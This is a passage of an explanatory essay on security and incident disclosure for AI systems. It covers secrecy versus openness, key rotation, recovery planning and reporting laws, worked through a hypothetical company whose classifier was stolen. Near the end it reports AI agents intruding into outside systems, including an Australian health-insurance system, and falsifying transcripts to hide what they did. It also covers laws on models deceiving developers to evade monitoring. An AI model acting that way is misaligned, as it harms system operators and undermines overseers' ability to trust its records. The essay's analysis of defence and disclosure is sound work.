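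Park and Park prove that if V_B is at least 2k, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by someone malicious than a flaw found in the open system. They extend the result to many hackers and many systems. When there are enough hackers, and malicious ones are more likely to stand to gain very large rewards, a malicious hacker is also more likely overall to be the first to find a flaw in each closed system.

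Hiding the design can still help. If k is 6 in the example, the malicious hacker expects only 4 from the closed system and prefers the open one. Hiding the design can also help when there are few hackers, because possibly nobody will examine the closed system. If the average number of hackers who examine it is one, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. If the average is five, the chance is below 1%.

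The model ends when someone finds a flaw, and assumes that an honest finder makes the system safer by getting the flaw fixed. That assumption suits ordinary software better than a classifier, which retraining may only partly repair, or an AI model that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention a similar suggestion, that AI is more like biosecurity than computer security because its vulnerabilities are hard to fix. They also acknowledge that publishing the measure a system optimises can make that measure less useful, since people will game it, and they know of no good parallel in security research.

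People who defend secrecy can reply that it delays attackers. The model does not test this directly, because each hacker makes a single choice and the defender never changes the system. Suppose attackers need about a month to work out which patterns of orders Tarnbrook investigates. Hiding the patterns is worthwhile if Tarnbrook switches to new ones every two weeks, but if it never does, secrecy only delays the attackers by a month. AI may shorten such delays, since Park and Park note that it has made searching for vulnerabilities much faster and open to more people.

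Tarnbrook therefore publishes a general description of its safeguards but keeps its keys, test questions and current patterns secret. It also pays outside researchers to attack the classifier and asks them to report their findings privately.

### Two objections

Frequent replacement can cause errors of its own. Suppose Tarnbrook has 30 keys, and each replacement has a 1 in 500 chance of cutting off a program that still needs the old key. Replacing every key weekly would cause about three outages a year, while replacing them every three months would cause about one every four years. How often to replace keys therefore depends on how reliable the procedure is. If automation reduced the risk to 1 in 10,000, weekly replacement would cause about one outage every six years. A company can also be ready to replace a key quickly without replacing it often, and rehearsing on a copy of the system finds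 many errors before they affect customers.

Detecting a compromise also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one estimate. A company might accept that cost for its most dangerous models but not for a shop's chatbot, which could use a decoy key instead for almost nothing.

A more serious objection is that planning for recovery may weaken prevention. A company that expects to repair any damage may take more risks, and money it spends on reserves can't be spent on keeping intruders out. Suppose a compromise has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 million, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. The company can afford either better defenses, which would halve the chance of a compromise, or a recovery plan, which would undo all the reversible damage.

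| Share of the damage that is reversible | Expected yearly loss with better locks | Expected yearly loss with a recovery plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $1.8 million |

In this example, the recovery plan is the better choice if more than half the damage is reversible. A stolen access key is usually near the top of the table, and leaked weights are near the bottom. The objection is therefore right about weights, and about any classifier meant to block answers so dangerous that even one is unacceptable. In these cases, a company should spend mainly on prevention and should not accept more risk because it has a recovery plan.

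Some preparations help whether or not the damage can be reversed. Limiting what each key opens reduces the damage, and a halt that works within seconds can interrupt a theft of weights before it is complete. A spare key or an unused set of questions helps only after the damage has occurred.

### Who has to be told

After its break-in, Tarnbrook first contacts the people who need to act. It warns the 400 customers that someone may use their order details to impersonate the company. It tells the AI company whose model it uses about the theft, because prompts that get past the stolen classifier might work elsewhere. If any of the customers are in the EU, data protection law normally requires Tarnbrook to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, so the deadline would be 13:00 on Friday.

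Deciding whom to contact about a flaw in a model can be hard. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that can be made to repeat private training data. Someone who finds this flaw could tell the model's developer, the owner of the data or the people the data describes, but the interests of these parties may conflict.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois requires the report within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. These laws would not apply to Tarnbrook, which only uses such a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the laws also leave out many incidents at developers.

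All three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". On this reading, a developer would not have to report a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone, even though that is when other people would have the most time to prepare.

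Arnold and Llerena doubted that the laws covered the break-in at Hugging Face, partly because it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found small falsifications in some transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. It would still be hard to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

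Companies often decide for themselves when to tell the people affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected by the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In June, one of OpenAI's agents entered a system connected to Australia's national health insurance scheme, and OpenAI waited until September to tell Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable. Unless the system's operators noticed the intrusion themselves, they went about three months without knowing they had a weakness to find and repair.

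Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred. If writing a full report would interfere with responding to the incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details after resolving it. They also want governments to be able to pass warnings on to vulnerable companies, which could then replace a shared credential or patch a shared flaw before an attacker reached them.
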